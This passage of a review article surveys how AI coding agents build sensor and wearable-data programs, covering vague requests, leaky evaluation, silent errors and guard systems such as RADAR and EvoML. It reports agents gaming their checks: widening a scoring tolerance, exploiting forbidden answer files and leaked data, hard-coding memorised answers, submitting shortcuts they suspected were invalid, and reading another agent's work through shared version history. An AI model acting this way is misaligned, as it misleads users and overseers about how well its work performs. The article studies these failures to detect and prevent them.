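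Real users leave out much more. In *Exploring Influence Factors on LLM Suitability for No-Code Development*, Wang, Kapp and colleagues (2025) reused 26 people's descriptions of four smart-home tasks. One person wanted the humidifier to come on when the air was too dry but did not say how dry that was. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into code in a single pass, without a build agent's repair loop. The code ran without errors in 89% of cases but did everything the user had asked in only 68%, so about a fifth of the programs ran normally but left something out.

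Complexity was not the only cause, since several of the models failed more often on tasks made up of three unrelated instructions than on a single, more intricate one. Wording also mattered. GPT-4o's rate of complete success fell by 12 percentage points when Wang and colleagues machine-translated the descriptions from Chinese into English. Their scoring checked whether the requested actions took place but ignored anything extra the program did, so the true success rates may be lower.

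Users may not notice when a less detailed request leads to a less accurate program. In a study of AutoIOT, five IoT experts and 15 non-experts requested a program that recognises activities from radio tags. Both groups' programs beat a hand-written baseline. The experts specified more, such as the data format and training procedure, and typically got more accurate programs. Yet the non-experts gave higher ratings for overall satisfaction, for how well the program met their requirements and for the readability of the code and manual.

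Shen and colleagues see this partly as a strength, because the model filled gaps that the non-experts had left. That may be true, but someone who never thought of a requirement cannot mark the program down for missing it, so the ratings are poor evidence that the programs were right. The comparison is also rough because there were only five experts. The non-experts were not typical device owners either, since 12 of the 20 participants had doctoral-level education and at least seven of those 12 must have been non-experts.

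### Misreading the request the same way every time

If an agent filled the gaps at random, comparing several runs would expose its guesses. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested this method on general software. Four models each tried to fix 50 known bugs in Python projects, five times per bug, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked.

| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs that fixed the bug | Bugs with five submissions, all wrong |
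|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

For most bugs, a model succeeded either on all five runs or on none. The wrong fixes for a bug also tended to resemble one another. Some resemblance is expected because all five deal with the same code, but one case shows a clear misreading. A library for astronomers was silently converting a certain kind of table column, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. On all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps.

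Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct. Even agreement between models can be misleading, since all four models failed on the same eight bugs in every run.

Simple extra instructions did little to raise success rates. When Mehta had the agents state their understanding of the bug before editing, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, although the number of bugs it got wrong on every run fell from 19 to 16. An agent that has misread the request will presumably write a test for the wrong behaviour.

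The models also often changed code that was already correct. In a smaller experiment, Mehta fixed ten of the bugs in advance and gave the agents the original bug reports. Each of the four models still changed the code in at least 60% of its runs. AutoIOT's improvement rounds may make such changes more likely, since every round asks the model for a more advanced algorithm.

None of these tasks involved sensors, and newer models have replaced all four. Agents might do worse on sensor programs because these bug reports described a known fault and came with tests written by people who understood it, while an owner's request for a heartbeat program usually has neither.

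### Whether agents ask

When a request is unclear, an agent can ask the user for the missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested whether models do this by replacing 500 detailed bug reports with short summaries. None of the models asked unless the prompt explicitly told them they could.

Even agents that can decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs and asks the user for clarification when they behave differently, but it asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* starts from a possible question, writes a program for each plausible answer and runs them. It asks the user the question only if the programs behave differently. On a set of short programming problems, *CONTRA* identified the important questions better than the other methods, with agents based on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok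 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The method would suit the heartbeat program, since versions written for different sampling rates produce different pulse rates. But the agent must first detect that the sampling rate is uncertain.

Sensor requests are also unclear in a different way from those in most tests. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, makes clear problems vague by removing the goal or replacing technical terms with everyday ones. "Find every heartbeat" is a clear sentence, but it leaves out facts about the device and its signal, such as the sampling rate. The owner may not know these facts, so they could answer the agent's question with a confident guess.

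Even good answers to an agent's questions do not guarantee a good program. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The requests were incomplete, and the models were told to ask a simulated client about critical details before writing any code. The client had the full requirements, and another model checked its replies. The models then had to build the software without further help.

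GPT-6 Astra did best, with software that passed every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 followed with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%, while the weakest model managed 39%. In a separate run, the models answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these but still failed a third of the tasks, partly because a single failed test fails the whole task. Models that understood the client better also tended to build better software, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models.

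When requirements emerged after the first request in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This suggests that questions are most useful early. An intervention point before coding could catch many of these requirements, but some come up only after the work is well under way.

### When a signal is missing

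A request rarely mentions what should happen when a sensor stops working. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Exploring and Self-Evolving Paradigm for Adaptive Edge AI Development*, tested how existing agents cope with this. The team, which shares several members with AutoIOT's, rebuilt AutoIOT and two other systems, AutoEmbed and IoTPilot, which write software for small embedded devices. The task was to recognise activities from radio tags, Wi-Fi and millimetre-wave radar. The researchers randomly removed some of the data and repeated the test 100 times.

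Only 32% of the programs ran, and 8% performed about as well as a leading hand-written program. The 68% that did not run failed when a signal was missing, because their models could not handle a varying set of inputs. The agents also combined the signals without first testing the code for each one, which made faults harder to locate.

These results are far worse than those in the original AutoIOT study, but the task was harder, and the missing data broke an assumption that the agents were not designed to check. The authors also had a new system to promote, though one of the systems that failed in their tests was also their own.

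All three agents follow a fixed sequence of steps, so the team next tried a single agent that could choose its own. It had to write a similar program and install it on a Jetson Nano. Of 100 runs, 8 succeeded. The other 92 failed in three ways:

- In 16 runs, the agent repeated the same action, such as searching for information about the dataset, and never finished.
- In 18 runs, the program did not suit the device. It needed software that the Jetson Nano could not run, or more memory or processing power than it had.
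- In 58 runs, the agent chose methods that were too general or out of date.

The first two problems are fairly easy to detect, since a harness can stop a loop and a program that doesn't fit the device will usually crash. The most common failure, using an outdated method, was the hardest to notice because it produces no error message.

### How SE2 chooses its next step

The team's new system, SE2, also lets the agent choose its own steps but divides the work among several agents. At each step, a *coordinator* reads a summary of the work so far and chooses one of five operations: retrieve information, reason about the results, write code, test it or quit. It passes an instruction and the relevant background to a specialised agent, which uses its tools until it has finished, then sends back a summary. The coordinator can repeat an operation or return to an earlier one, for example by searching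 again after a failed test.

SE2 adds two kinds of feedback. One comes from small test programs that run on the target device and measure things like available memory. The other comes from the coordinator, which uses the test results to grade the other agents' work and sends weak answers back for revision.

The other kind trains the models themselves. Each specialised agent grades the coordinator's choices. If the coordinator chooses to write code, for example, the coding agent might rate that choice 4 out of 5. Each of the other three agents rates how likely it is that its own operation should have come next, and SE2 subtracts that rating from 5. If the testing agent gives 1, the retrieving agent 3 and the reasoning agent 0, their scores become 4, 2 and 5. With equal weights, the coordinator's choice scores 3.75, the average of the four scores. *Reinforcement fine-tuning* then adjusts the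 model so that it makes high-scoring choices more often.

Shen and colleagues ran SE2 on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and compared it with eight other systems, including GitHub Copilot, AutoIOT and GPIoT. They report these gains over the other systems:

| Task | Programs that ran | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising activities on a Raspberry Pi | 39% higher | 26.5% higher accuracy |
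| Answering questions about images on a Jetson Nano | 52.8% higher | 23.9% more correct answers |
| Detecting objects for a self-driving car on a laptop | 50% higher | not given in the discussion of results |

On an expanded version of IoTBench, SE2's programs passed all the tests on the first attempt 17% more often than the others' did.

The intermediate steps help explain the gains. The activity-recognition request did not give the data's dimensions. The fixed sequences often got stuck there, but SE2 wrote a short script to look them up. In the driving task, the researchers again removed some signals. SE2's first model could not handle the gaps, but SE2 found the problem in its own tests and changed the model. The other agents kept switching processing methods without finding the cause.

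The single agent could also choose its next step but succeeded only 8 times in 100, so that freedom cannot fully explain SE2's better results. When the team removed the feedback from the device, SE2's success rate fell by 66% and it took twice as long to produce working code. Removing the extra training also lowered the success rate. SE2 had trained on a fifth of the expanded IoTBench, which may have helped it on the rest, even though the tasks were different. Its training also rewarded code quality, one of the measures on which it beat the others.

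Another weakness of the training is that the agents do much of the grading themselves, and the testing agent writes its own test cases. If all the agents misunderstand the request in the same way, they could reward one another for the mistake.

The researchers also let 20 people request whatever they liked, from motion sensing to controlling actuators, and both experts and non-experts gave the programs high ratings. As in the AutoIOT study, these ratings are better evidence of user satisfaction than of correctness.

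### Results with newer models

Tests of AI-written sensor programs have used models much older than the current ones. The AutoIOT study used GPT-4, the smart-home study used GPT-4o, and even SE2, from 2026, used o4-mini. The SWE-Clar results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are the closest available guide to current models, but they concern general software. Newer models probably write fewer empty functions and invent fewer packages than GPT-4 did. It is less clear how much better they are at noticing that a request leaves out the sampling rate.

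A more recent trial with real sensor data kept a person involved. Thareja, Mandal and Deelman (2026), in *From Sensors to Insight*, used mainly Claude Opus 4.5 to build programs that analyse air quality, earthquakes and soil moisture. The user was new to Pegasus, the software that ran the analyses. They gave Claude a working program that detects orca calls in underwater recordings and asked it to keep the structure and replace the parts specific to whales.

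The first air-quality program took three or four prompts but needed seven runs before it worked from start to finish. Most of the trouble came from configuration. For instance, the program once could not download any measurements because the environment it ran in lacked the password for the data service. Adding a forecast took another three or four prompts and only two or three runs. The later programs reused the air-quality one, and each of the three took roughly 8 to 12 hours of work in total.

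Starting from a proven program settles many choices that a short request leaves open, which may be why so few of the problems were in the analysis itself. But those were only the problems that stopped a run or left a file missing. Thareja and colleagues measured how much effort the programs took to build, not how accurate the forecasts were.

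## Testing whether the reported accuracy is real

In AutoIOT's heartbeat task, the agent wrote both the detector and the code that scored it. Lenient scoring raises the reported accuracy just as a better detector would, and an agent can write lenient scoring code without intending to mislead.

The harness or a person scores a sensor program by comparing its output with the ground truth. For activity recognition, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of windows with the right label. A heartbeat detector can both miss beats and report false ones, so precision and recall are more informative. If the program learns from examples, the data should be split into three parts. The program learns from the *training set*, the agent compares versions on the *validation set*, and the *test set* stays untouched until the program is finished. The test score is a fair estimate of future accuracy only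 if the test set was not used to build the program and resembles the readings the program will process in use.

### A wider tolerance

A detector rarely marks a beat at exactly the same reading as the ground truth, so the scoring code must allow some distance between the two. In the AutoIOT study, Shen and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage of peaks identified within a set tolerance. When they told the agent to raise the accuracy, its program widened the tolerance.

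Suppose a recording has ten marked beats, and the detector places one mark near each. Its marks are off by 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 90, 120 and 140 milliseconds.

| Tolerance | Beats counted as correct | Reported accuracy | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 6 of 10 | 60% | 55 ms |
| 100 ms | 8 of 10 | 80% | 55 ms |
| 150 ms | 10 of 10 | 100% | 55 ms |

The detector is the same in every row. At 75 beats a minute, the beats are 800 milliseconds apart, so with a tolerance of 400 milliseconds, every moment in the recording is within tolerance of a beat. If the score is the share of marks within tolerance of a beat, marks placed at random would score 100%.

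Whether a tolerance of 150 milliseconds is too generous depends on the purpose. An average pulse over a minute hardly changes if the marks are a tenth of a second off, but the same error could hide an irregular rhythm or make a regular one look irregular. The person who wants the result should therefore choose the tolerance before the agent starts, and the harness should apply it. Shen and colleagues warn that the model may worsen other important measures to improve the one it was given.

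### The best of five

AutoIOT's model picks the best of its five versions by their results on the test recordings. This uses the recordings as a validation set, so no untouched data remains for testing.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the programs are equally good. Suppose five programs each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the agent tests them on 400 independent windows. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so chance alone would raise the accuracy the agent reports to about 82.3%.

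Windows from the same person are not independent, because someone with an unusual walk is hard to classify in every window. Suppose the 400 windows come from 20 people, with 20 windows each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be with independent windows, so the 400 windows give about as precise an estimate as 83 independent ones. The standard error rises to 4.4 points, and the expected gain from picking the best program rises to about 5 points.

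Both gains are upper bounds on the effect of selection, because all five programs run on the same windows and a difficult window tends to lower all their scores. If the programs' scores had a correlation of 0.75, the gains would be half as large. But the calculation omits the inflation that can occur because AutoIOT's model receives the results after every round and can adapt the next version to those particular recordings.

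In tests on general machine-learning tasks, agents ranked modestly lower because they chose submissions by validation score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents running on GLM 5.2 in past Kaggle competitions, where results can be ranked against human entries. When an agent made several independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, it ranked 6.8 percentile points below its best attempt on the hidden test. In a single long session the gap was 1.9 points, and the researchers attribute the smaller gap to the agent reusing the same validation code throughout. These gaps measure the rank lost by choosing on a noisy score, not how far the score itself was inflated.

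Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found almost no inflation in validation scores when Claude-based agents saw only those scores, even over runs of up to several hundred rounds. They argue that successful methods can usually be described in a few dozen tokens, which leaves little room for quirks of the validation data. However, their smallest validation sets had 5,000 examples, which puts the standard error at 80% accuracy below 0.6 percentage points. A sensor dataset with 20 people offers much less protection against inflated scores.

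### The same person in training and test

If the agent shuffles the windows of an activity-recognition dataset and sets a fifth of them aside for testing, most test windows will have a close neighbour in the training set, from the same minute of the same person's walk. If windows overlap by half, each one also shares half its readings with the next. The program can then score well by learning how the people in the dataset move, which helps little with anyone new. An agent can easily make this mistake because the standard splitting function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, shuffles the rows by default.

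*Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) measured the effect using *k-fold cross-validation*, which divides the data into k parts and tests on each part after training on the rest. Dividing the data randomly instead of by person raised the measured performance by about 10%, and by 16% when the windows overlapped. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on small devices, cites a similar average drop of ten percentage points in accuracy when the same people or readings no longer appear in both the training and test data.

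Human researchers make the same mistake. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) lists published studies that randomly split overlapping windows, including one that reported 96.54% accuracy on smartwatch data. An agent that searches the web for a method, as AutoIOT does, may copy the faulty split too.

To avoid testing a program on people it trained on, researchers can put all of a person's windows of sensor data in either the training set or the test set. With few participants, the result then depends heavily on who ends up in the test set. Two widely used datasets, Opportunity and PAMAP2, have only four and nine people, respectively. Researchers therefore often use *leave-one-subject-out* testing, in which each person takes a turn as the test set while the program trains on everyone else.

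Splitting data by person keeps test participants out of the training set only if the participant identifiers are right. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist motion sensors, reports that one public dataset contained the same participant's recordings twice, under numbers 46 and 48. The original split put one copy in training and the other in testing. Every model trained for the benchmark classified participant 48's clips more accurately than those of anyone else in the test set, with 88% to 100% correct, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five participants. Comparing the files would have exposed the duplicate, which a check for repeated participant numbers would have missed.

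Splitting by time means training on the earlier part of each recording and testing on the later part, with a gap between them so that no window includes data from both. This tests whether the program keeps working for people whose data it was trained on. The owner of the chest patch needs a program that works for one person, so a time split would suit them if some of their own beats were reliably marked. A company selling the patch to people who aren't in the training data needs a split by person, and it needs both splits if its program will also adapt to each buyer.

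Some kinds of data leakage inflate accuracy much more than others. In eight classification tasks on tabular data, *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found that duplicate rows clearly inflated accuracy, as did features built or selected using the test labels. Scaling the data or filling gaps with statistics from the whole dataset had almost no effect on average. That second result may not hold for sensor data, because the rows in these tasks were independent and sensor windows are not. Still, anyone with little time to check a program should start with the split between training and test data and any step that uses labels.

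### How often agents take the shortcut

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in artificial data and counted how often agents used them. One task closely resembles the problem of having the same person on both sides. Each row belongs to a user or device, and the value to predict is the sum of three parts:

value = pattern in the measurements + fixed offset of the device + noise

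In the first task, the same devices appear in the training data and the visible test set, so a program can look up each device's offset from its training rows. A hidden test set contains only new devices, for which the lookup is useless. The second task plants near-copies of test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels are assigned by coin flip, so a program cannot legitimately do better than chance.

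The agents had to get the best score on the visible test set. They could not change the scoring code, but they could open the file containing the correct answers, although the instructions forbade using those answers directly. Across seven agents, AI judges found that 57.1% of the submitted programs exploited a shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for shared devices, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 76.1%.

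Not all of this is cheating, because learning each device's offset is good practice if the program will run on those same devices. In half the runs, nobody had told the agent otherwise. In the other half, the prompt warned against leakage and overlapping users or devices, yet agents still used shortcuts in 54.0% of runs, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. In 34.7% of the runs where both judges agreed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had used a shortcut, it wrote that the shortcut might not be valid and submitted the program anyway.

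*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to sensor work because it used real recordings. Agents had to identify which verses of the Quran people had recited, using error-prone transcripts of 258 audio recordings. Claude Code, with Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, each had three runs. The score measured error, with 2.0 for an empty program and about zero for a perfect one.

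In the first experiment, the agents worked on the same recordings that determined their score, and the error report printed the correct answers. Codex reached an average of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude. But each of Codex's programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, largely as memorised answers, while Claude's had none. One Codex program had a rule that recognised a single garbled transcript and returned its verse.

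The researchers then hid part of the data, removed the answers from the error reports, told the agents about the hidden test and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, but the scores on visible data were still too good. One Codex program scored 0.0075 on the recordings it could see and a worse 0.0869 on the hidden ones. Even so, Codex's programs were better than Claude's at finding and separating the verses in hidden recordings. A program with an inflated score can therefore still be good, but the score alone is not enough to judge how good. The researchers made all four changes together, so it is unclear which one stopped the memorising.

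### A test set the agent cannot read

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that never scores its own work. The harness gives the agent 80% of the labelled data for training, scores each version on another 10% in a separate container, and returns only the score. It uses the last 10% only to pick the final version. With this setup, performance kept improving during long searches, and the team concluded that the decline seen in earlier systems came mostly from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data.

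AIRA2 splits its data at random, so if the data were overlapping sensor windows, the hidden sets would contain windows that overlap the training windows. The program would then score too well even if the agent never saw a hidden label. A harness for sensor data should first split the data by person or time period and then hide one part.

Test data and other agents' work also have to be physically out of an agent's reach. Before Askarbekuly and colleagues isolated the runs, one Codex run used the shared version-control history to read another agent's unfinished solution. The team discarded that run and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project, with no test data on the disk.

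Even a hidden test set gives away a little information each time the agent receives a score. Bertran and colleagues reduced this to one bit by telling the agent only whether a new version beat the previous best. On all eight of their datasets, the agents did at least as well as with full scores. The method also limits how far a classifier's test accuracy can stray from its true accuracy:

largest error = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

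Here n is the number of independent test examples, N is the number of different sequences of answers the agent could have received, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit does not hold. For the seventh improvement in up to 50 attempts, N is about 14 million. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 points. With 400 examples it is almost 17 points, which is too wide to be of much use. One-bit feedback is still sensible with a small test set, but it does not remove the uncertainty caused by having so few examples.

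Fixing several measures in advance helps expose misleading gains in accuracy. In the ten-beat example, accuracy rose to 100% while the average timing error stayed at 55 milliseconds, so reporting both would have exposed the change. Separate measures also show when a rare failure accounts for most of the total error. The hidden Quran data included only two recordings without any recitation, and a single mistake on one of them raised a Codex program's total error from 0.088 to 0.588. Anyone who saw only the total would have thought the program was bad at finding verses. However, overlap between training and test data can inflate all the measures at once, and no measure can reveal an error in the ground truth. In the Quran study, both agents flagged the same label as probably wrong, and a human reviewer later confirmed the error.

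### Gates that reject a program

A *validation gate* is a check that the program must pass before the agent can continue. *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoML, a system with a gate after each of its four phases, from preparing the data to exporting the finished program. At each gate, ordinary code checks that the expected files exist in the right format and that every step finished. A GPT-5.5 agent then uses written notes on good practice to judge whether the result suits the task. If a check fails, the system sends the reasons back for another attempt. If repeated attempts fail, it tries a minimal version, and it stops if that fails too.

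In one case, the program had prepared CT scans with a method meant for MRI. The files were all in order and the code had run, so only the last check caught the mistake. Without the checks, quality fell from 0.92 to 0.74 (1 is perfect) on outlining organs and from 0.95 to 0.71 on reconstructing images from raw scanner data, but it hardly changed on the easiest task. These tasks used medical images, so it is unknown how much the checks would help with sensor-data software.

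In the same study, Codex and Claude Code created their input data for the reconstruction task from the finished images instead of using the scanner's measurements, which made the problem easier. Their programs ran and produced models, so a check of files and exit codes would miss this. Such a check would also miss a shuffled split of sensor windows. EvoML's third check could catch the shuffled split, but only if its notes cover splitting by person and the model applies the rule correctly.

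Other systems look specifically for leaks. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a machine-learning agent that wrote scripts that used test data while preparing the training data. A model added to the system now inspects this part of the code before each run and rewrites it if necessary. Simple text searches are less useful. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a deliberately oversensitive scan for leaked answers produced 348 hits, but human review found no real leaks among them. Agents had often only used the phrase "ground truth" for their own test cases.

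In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) measured how many faults a model-based auditor catches. They planted 75 faults among 125 logged decisions, including leaked test data and randomly shuffled time series. The auditor found 68 and raised five false alarms. It missed faults whose descriptions in the log gave no clear sign of a problem.

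Real logs would probably contain a much smaller share of faults. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were faulty, an auditor with the same error rates would find about 45 of them and raise about 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct. Blocking the agent on every warning would therefore mostly block sound decisions.

An auditor also needs the agent's logs and code, not just its final report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could tell when automated research systems had leaked test data. The model was right 45.5% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is worse than chance, and 80% of the time when also given the logs and code. Detection of results picked after the fact rose from 53.5% to 70%. A harness should therefore keep the code, score and log of every version, including those the agent discarded, so that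 a reader can tell how many versions it tried.

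## Errors that leave a normal-looking result

A sensor program can pass a fair test and still give its owner misleading results, usually without any visible sign of an error. The owner's data may contain duplicates, gaps or a change of device that the test recordings lacked, or the program may calculate something slightly different from what the owner wanted.

### Traps in data from wearables

Many people carry a phone and wear a watch that both count the same steps, so a program that adds up every row of step data counts many steps twice. In *Passive Sensor Data for Characterizing States of Increased Risk* (2022), a study of binge eating, 771 of 815 participants had step data from both an iPhone and an Apple Watch, so the researchers used only the watch data. When Kodathala and colleagues included this kind of overlap in a synthetic record, gpt-oss-120b reported 11,405 steps for a day with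 7,409.

Health platforms remove only some duplicates. According to *Read aggregated data*, a Google guide to Android's Health Connect, the platform keeps data from only one app when several record the same activity or sleep, but combines data from every app for all other types. An agent that has seen correct step totals could easily assume that water intake totals are correct too, although two apps may have logged the same glass.

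Dates cause a different kind of error. If a program starts each day at midnight UTC, the world's reference time, and the wearer lives five hours behind UTC, a run after 7 p.m. local time counts towards the next day. The monthly total hardly changes, so the error is easy to miss. Days also vary in length. A traveller who flies six time zones east has a local day of 18 hours, and the day clocks go back in autumn has 25. Google advises developers who use its Health API to request daily totals from the service instead of working out the length of each day themselves.

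If a watch has not synced lately, the most recent days are empty or incomplete, and a late sync may not restore everything. Fitabase, a company that collects wearable data for researchers, says that Google Health devices store minute-level data for only five to seven days. After that, they delete the oldest readings but keep daily totals. A program that uses the minute-level data would then find a gap on a day that has a correct total.

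Switching to a new wearable can change the recorded resting heart rate even when the wearer's actual heart rate stays the same. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared five wearables with an ECG over 536 nights. The average error in resting heart rate was 1.67% for a third-generation Oura ring and 2.71% for a Polar watch, or about 1 and 1.6 beats a minute at a pulse of 60. Errors this small hardly matter on a single night, but if the old device reads low and the new one reads high, the change can look like a loss of fitness. A program that compares wearers with their own past should therefore start a new baseline when the device changes.

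### When a gap becomes a zero

A watch that records heart rate once a minute should produce 1,440 readings a day. Suppose the wearer takes it off for nine hours, so only 900 readings arrive, with an average of 72 beats a minute. If the program stores the 540 missing readings as zeros, the daily average becomes

(900 × 72 + 540 × 0) / 1,440 = 45

An average heart rate of 45 is too low for most people, but a range check on the daily average might accept it because a trained athlete's resting pulse can be that low. Applying the same check to each reading would catch the error, because it would reject the readings of zero.

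The size of the error depends on how long the wearer keeps the watch on. With 1,200 readings and the same average, the program would report 60. A weekly chart of these figures would mostly show wear time, and a doctor could mistake a change in wear time for a change in the heart.

Leaving out the gaps gives 72, which is the right average for the recorded minutes but perhaps not for the whole day. If the watch was charging overnight and the sleeping pulse was 55, the true daily average was about 66. The program should report 72 with its coverage, 62.5% of the day (900 of 1,440 minutes).

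Gaps of this size are common. In *Evaluating Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis* (2026), the median Fitbit user had heart-rate data for 53.0% of the possible hours, compared with 28.8% for Apple Watch users and 15.8% for Samsung Galaxy watch users.

A build agent can copy the practice of replacing missing data with zero from official documentation. Google's sample code for Health Connect replaces an empty result with zero, even for minimum heart rate. A developer describes a similar substitution in the Apple forum thread *Intermittent missing historical step counts from HKStatisticsCollectionQuery on iOS 27 beta*. In August 2026, a customer's phone returned step counts for only the latest two days, without an error, and the app treated the other days as zero. Apple's Health app still showed the steps. The report concerns one customer on a test version of iOS, and the developer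 could not reproduce the fault reliably.

Zero is a valid step count, so a range check cannot catch a false zero. Google's *Data presence and true zeros* explains that the older Fitbit Web API often returned zeros when nobody was wearing the device. The newer Google Health API returns a record with no step count when the wearer sits still, and no record when the device is off the wrist. A program that discards incomplete records, a common cleaning step, would delete these true zeros and overstate how active the wearer was.

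Some devices fill gaps in their data with plausible values. *The Validation and Accuracy of Wearable Heart Rate Trackers in Children* (2025) describes a sensor shirt that shows a heart rate of 70, or the last known value, wherever a reading is missing. The researchers could not determine how much of the shirt's data was missing. A build agent would have to learn about this from the shirt's documentation, because a single filled-in value looks like a real measurement.

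Agents also write code that returns zero instead of an error. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick often guessed the wrong column name, such as "age" instead of "AGE_YRS", and added checks that kept the program running when the column was missing. The code then returned an average of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers. In most of its successful runs, the model recovered from such errors, presumably because the results were absurd. It would have less reason to recheck a wrong but plausible result, such as a heart rate of 45.

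### An audit of 580 failed runs

The best counts of such errors come from general data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plans against the results of its code. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DS-STAR attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, which include scientific and financial data, and scored zero on 580. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. Those 405 runs are 38% of all tasks, a figure that excludes errors in runs that received partial credit.

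The researchers sorted the silent errors into five categories. The examples from wearable data in this table are illustrations, not cases from the audit.

| Category | Example with wearable data |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | The program averages all heart-rate readings, but the owner wanted the resting rate. |
| Wrong transformation | It matches each night's sleep with the wrong day's steps. |
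| Wrong calculation | It adds up daily averages where it should average them. |
| Wrong output | It returns hours when the request asked for minutes. |
| Fabricated or unsupported data | It fills in a missing night with an invented duration. |

In one of the audited tasks, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined the two tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the software paired each entry in one with every entry in the other. The code ran without an error and produced a tidy table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless.

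### How RADAR checks an operation before it runs

Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to turn some of these silent errors into visible ones. It works in five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, ordinary code examines each file and records its columns, typical values and location. It also records the *coverage* of this examination, meaning whether it read the whole file or only part.
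2. A language model breaks the question into the pieces of information it requires and selects the files likely to contain them. The agent receives relevant rows and passages, their positions in the files and a report of what the system left out.
3. The agent analyses the data through eight *typed operations*, such as loading a table, listing a column's values, running a database query and submitting the answer. For a query, it has to name the input tables and the result. RADAR records what each operation returned, including the number of rows.
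4. Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with these records. It rejects a column name that appears in none of the inputs, a filter value that cannot match anything, and a combination of two tables with no rule for pairing their rows. If the records are not sufficient for a particular check, RADAR skips it.
5. After the query runs, RADAR warns the agent about suspicious results, such as an empty table. An empty table can be correct, so the agent decides whether to accept it.

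On the ranking task, RADAR rejected the combination at the fourth step, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. In another task, DS-STAR lost a whole year of data when it combined two tables using a join that drops unmatched rows. RADAR had recorded an earlier inspection that revealed the missing year, and the agent used that record to guide its repair.

A missing value justifies rejecting a query only if every value in the column has been checked. Suppose the agent filters a table for the country "United States". If RADAR has listed every value in that column and found only "USA" and "Canada", the filter cannot match any row, so RADAR rejects the query and returns the two values. If the agent has seen only a preview of the table, "United States" might appear further down, and a rejection could block a correct analysis.

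RADAR treats a list of a column's values as complete only if

0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here L is the list, set(L) is L without repeats, d is the number of different non-empty values in the column, and τ is the maximum length for such a list. Vertical bars give the number of entries. The list must therefore contain every value exactly once and be short enough to return in full.

The same rule would work on a step table whose device column contains "watch" and "phone". With both values listed, RADAR would reject a filter for "Watch", because the capital letter would make it match nothing and the program could then report zero steps. RADAR should not reject a filter for "phone" just because a preview of the first fifty rows contains only "watch", since the phone may have been on a bedside table at the time.

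With the same language model, RADAR made 289 silent errors over the 1,054 tasks, compared with DS-STAR's 405. RADAR made fewer even though it answered more often, with 24 runs that delivered nothing compared with DS-STAR's 84. Silent errors made up 28.1% of RADAR's delivered answers and 41.8% of DS-STAR's. On KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks, RADAR scored 0.723, DS-STAR 0.484 and human experts 0.768.

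Both halves of the system helped reduce silent errors. The count rose from 289 to 377 without the checks and feedback, and to 409, about the same as for DS-STAR, without the evidence gathered in the first two steps. Yan and colleagues were auditing their own system and still found that more than a quarter of the delivered answers were wrong without any warning.

### Why wrong scope barely improved

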